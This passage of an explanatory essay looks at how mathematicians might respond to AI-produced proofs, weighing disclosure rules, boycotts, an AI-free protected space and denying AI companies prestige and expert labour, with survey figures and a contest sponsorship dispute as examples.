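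If mathematicians can't detect AI use, they can try to reduce what authors lose by disclosing it. Suppose that hiding AI use carries a 5% chance of losing 6, an expected loss of 0.3. Authors who care only about their careers will then disclose it only if they lose less than 0.3 by doing so. But in the table, even when most others abstain, abstaining is worthwhile only if using AI means losing at least 1. With detection this weak, a field can encourage people to disclose AI use or deter them from using it, but not both.

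According to De Bie, the publisher Springer plans to require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of the year. If authors answer honestly, the statements would help committees that want to reward AI-free work, since only 4% of the papers in De Bie's count included a statement that they were AI-free.

### Stopping AI mathematics altogether

Refusing to use AI would stop AI mathematics only if nearly everyone did it. Craven estimated that one person could produce two careful papers a day with AI, or about 60 a month. At that rate, about 105 people could match the 6,307 mathematics papers that arXiv received in August, though arXiv's monthly cap would force them to post most of their papers elsewhere.

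Even a complete boycott by universities would not stop companies from using AI to prove theorems. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after the Advisory Group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. Chu expects companies to continue whatever mathematicians do, and therefore also wants mathematicians to campaign for regulation. Laws could bind people who would never join a boycott, but mathematicians cannot pass them by themselves.

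Chu compares mathematicians to weavers, whose trade was once well paid and respected, and thinks the textile workers who destroyed mechanised looms were not so irrational economically. Lazić advises anyone who welcomes AI as a new industrial revolution to read about how the old one "ate its own children, for a century".

The weavers failed to stop the looms, partly because customers would buy cheaper cloth whoever made it. Mathematicians have more control over their market, since they decide which papers count when they hire. They are also freer to refuse AI than many other workers, such as a friend of Chu's in software engineering who could not give up ChatGPT and keep his job. Chu draws a comparison with trade unions, but a refusal would be harder to enforce than a strike, because mathematicians cannot see who uses a chatbot at home the way strikers can usually see who goes to work.

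### A protected space for human work

Mathematicians would need far fewer people to maintain a protected space without AI than to stop its use altogether. By October, 654 mathematicians had joined the AI-free caucus of the Association for Human Mathematics, according to Actu Alt Plus. If each wrote one paper a year, they could fill 13 journals that each publish 50 papers a year. They could also run seminars and referee each other's work. They would still need universities to pay their salaries. Chu wants mathematicians to persuade governments and non-profits to keep employing people even when models are better at proving theorems.

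Even when mathematicians agree to limit AI use, it is hard to keep AI results out of their work. One respondent to the MIT survey belonged to a lab that had agreed to work on a problem with little AI involvement. A visiting graduate student heard the lab present its unfinished work, then privately sent the lab's leader an AI-generated proof of one of the problems. Another respondent, who does not use AI, had seen AI work overtake collaborators' papers and was now afraid to discuss ongoing research.

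People in a protected space therefore can't rely on being the first to solve well-known problems, and would have to reward each other for something else, such as explaining a subject well. One respondent suggested that journals should publish a paper only if its author can submit a video lecture explaining it, much as Tao would expect authors to be able to give a clear talk.

Chu also mentions chess, which is more popular than ever even though engines play better than people. Chess organisers can keep engines out of a tournament by watching the players for a few hours, but nobody can watch a mathematician for the months that a proof may take. Supervised exams and contests are easier to protect, but they test only a small part of what research mathematicians do.

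### Denying companies prestige and labour

The best evidence that objections can affect AI companies comes from the Caltech Mathathon. Its student organisers asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting a much lower offer. Anthropic agreed, and OpenAI pledged the same amount. Under the original plan, teams would defend their results before leading mathematicians, which would test their understanding (Caltech Mathathon, 2026). The signatories of Chu's open letter still feared that the companies would take credit for the students' work, and asked the organisers to suspend the event.

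According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI then abruptly dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. The timing suggests the letter mattered, though OpenAI may have had other reasons. The trading firm XTX Markets and a non-profit led by Tao provided support instead. The objectors got a different contest and different sponsors, but not a suspension. One organiser said that 2,000 mathematicians had signed the letter and 2,000 people had applied to take part or judge.

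The companies needed the organisers' cooperation to sponsor a student contest, but they can run an internal model without anyone's cooperation. This may be why OpenAI refused its advisers' request to stop.

Expert labour is difficult to withhold because a company may need only one willing specialist to check a result. If 20 people are qualified and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 refuse is about 12%. Companies can also hire mathematicians, as Anthropic hired Alpöge, and Lazić complains that a new Fields medallist joined an AI company in July. Companies can also win cooperation by offering free subscriptions, which Chu wants mathematicians to refuse. In the MIT survey, 12% of those who answered the question about paying for subscriptions had free access from an AI lab.

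Prestige is easier for mathematicians to deny, because one willing expert cannot give a company the approval of a whole profession. In *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a June post on the siliconreckoner blog, Michael Harris argues that if AI companies have relied on mathematicians to vouch for their models, the Leiden Declaration may replace that support with another reason for investors to be nervous. This was more plausible in June than it is now, since a proof checker can show that a company's theorem is correct whether or not mathematicians approve of the company, though they can still refuse to call the theorem important.

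### What would count as success

A campaign to stop AI mathematics would succeed if companies stopped releasing results and authors stopped using AI for proofs. A fall in disclosed use would not prove that authors had stopped, because they might be hiding it. A real decline would be more likely if monthly submissions to arXiv's mathematics section also fell back towards January's 4,040. If disclosures fell while submissions kept rising, the campaign would have failed.

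A protected space will have succeeded if students who avoid AI are still finishing their doctorates and getting permanent posts in five or ten years, even if most mathematicians use AI. If almost everyone left in the AI-free caucus already had tenure when they joined, it will have failed.

A boycott that denies companies prestige and labour would succeed if a company cancelled a release because it could not find experts to check it, or stopped testing advanced problems on internal models to regain mathematicians' support. Losing the sponsorship of a student contest would be a much smaller concession. However many people sign it, the boycott will have failed if companies publish as before and use their own staff to check the results.
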